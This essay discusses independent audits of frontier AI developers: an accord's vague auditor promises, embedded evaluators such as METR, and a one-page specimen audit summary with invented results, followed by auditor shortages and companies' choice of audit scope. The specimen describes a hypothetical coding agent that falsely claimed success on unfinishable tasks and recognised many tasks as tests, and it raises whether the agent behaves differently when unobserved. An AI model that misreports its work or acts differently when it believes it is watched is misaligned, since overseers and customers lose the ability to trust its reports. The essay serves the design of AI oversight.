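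In Stan's headline, auditors "monitor model safety". But in the commitments listed in the same article, an internal team monitors model safety, and the companies' only promise about the external auditor is to hire one. This small slip shows how easily a promise to hire an auditor can be misreported as a promise about safety.

Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. She also warns that customers could read a narrow report as approval of the whole system, even if the auditor never examined some major risks. Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but her warning is still right. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, calls for rules partly to stop careless competitors from undercutting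 firms that do the work properly. The accusations against Delve suggest how bad that competition could get.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have much deeper access than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

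These evaluators write findings and don't issue certificates, so a company has no badge to display. They also study both what the models do and how the company manages them. METR is willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In November it said that an Anthropic risk report had understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research.

A company could still advertise the evaluators' presence as if it were a result. "METR works inside our company" describes access, much as "we have a SAS 70 audit" described paperwork. Redaction can also leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold evidence, but companies should have no right to redact the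 description of the audit's scope, including what the evaluators did not examine.

### A specimen summary

A public summary could fit on one page. The company, auditor and results below are invented.

*Audit summary: Example AI's coding agent, running Model 5*

*We tested the agent as customers use it, from March 6 to May 26, 2028. We did not examine the company's other models, including those that only its employees use.*

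| Question | What we did | What we found | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders steal the model? | Tried to break into the computers that store it | Two weaknesses, which the company has fixed | Moderate |
| Does the agent admit failure? | Gave it 1,000 tasks that it could not finish | It falsely claimed success in 12 | Limited |
| Does it help customers commit crimes? | Not tested: the company did not hire us to | No finding | None |
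| Does it harm emotionally vulnerable users? | Not tested: we lack the expertise | No finding | None |
| Will it behave as well when it believes nobody is watching? | No reliable test exists | Nobody can certify this yet | None |

*The agent showed signs of recognizing 310 of the 1,000 tasks as tests. All 12 false claims came from the other 690, a rate of 1.7%. Chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 1% and 3%. The agent may also have recognized tests without showing it, in which case the rate in ordinary work could be higher.*

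*These findings expire on November 30, 2028, or as soon as the company changes the model, gives the agent new tools or loosens its filters.*

*Example AI paid for this audit and chose the first two questions. It may quote any row of the table in full. It may not use this audit to call the agent "certified", "safe" or "aligned".*

The summary includes the untested questions because Deloitte's table for Horizon left out the part of the system that nobody had tested. The three kinds of gap also need different responses. The company can pay for the missing misuse test, and another auditor can study vulnerable users, but the last question needs more research before anyone can answer it.

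A reader could still misuse the 1.7% by comparing it with another company's figure. If the other auditor set easier tasks, the less honest agent might have the lower rate. Such comparisons will be safe only when auditors use the same tasks, but developers could then train their models to do well on those tasks.

### Would buyers read it?

Most shoppers ignore the disclaimer on dietary supplements, and a busy purchasing department may ignore the last three rows of the specimen too. Buyers are more likely to heed these rows because each names a particular unknown, as the explanations in Schwartz and Woloshin's drug trial did, but those explanations helped only a minority of the people who needed them. Before anyone adopts a format, researchers should show different versions to real buyers, ask them whether the auditor found the model honest, and change any version that buyers misread, even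 if it is complete.

Auditors can also make an audit's limits clear without relying on buyers to read about them. A purchasing form could have a separate box for each of the four risks, so that a security audit fills only one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker listing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions, and it could use the same boxes.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for small ones. An AAL-2 audit at about $1 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could exclude a startup from contracts that require one. Desai argues that expectations should match the risks. A small company could then buy a limited audit of the one risk that matters most to its customers, and the summary would show three empty rows without implying wrongdoing.

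The shortage of auditors is harder to fix with money. MultiState calculates that Illinois has allowed about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues note that many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it, and propose barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, which would shrink the pool further. METR now has staff at, or agreements with, both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a problem, it may go undetected at two of the leading companies.

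The supply of auditors also affects what gets audited. There are many security auditors but few people who can test a model for deception. A company that has to hire an auditor by December 31 may well choose a security firm, which will examine the areas it knows. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

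The available criteria are also most complete for security. Brundage and colleagues compared the four risks with leading companies' policies, the California and New York laws, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Information security was the only risk that all of them covered fully. The companies' policies and the state laws covered misuse and unintended behavior only in part. An auditor who checks a company against its own commitments will therefore have the most to check in security, the area that existing certificates already cover most.

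It is hard to stop a company from picking the easiest scope as long as it chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the work and to draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors, and urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine. These changes will take time. Meanwhile, a fixed list of questions would at least expose a narrow scope, because the company would have to publish "not tested" beside every question it had avoided. Customers can ask why a single company didn't test honesty, but if all six companies skip it, the omission will look normal, and a large customer or a regulator will have to insist on the test.
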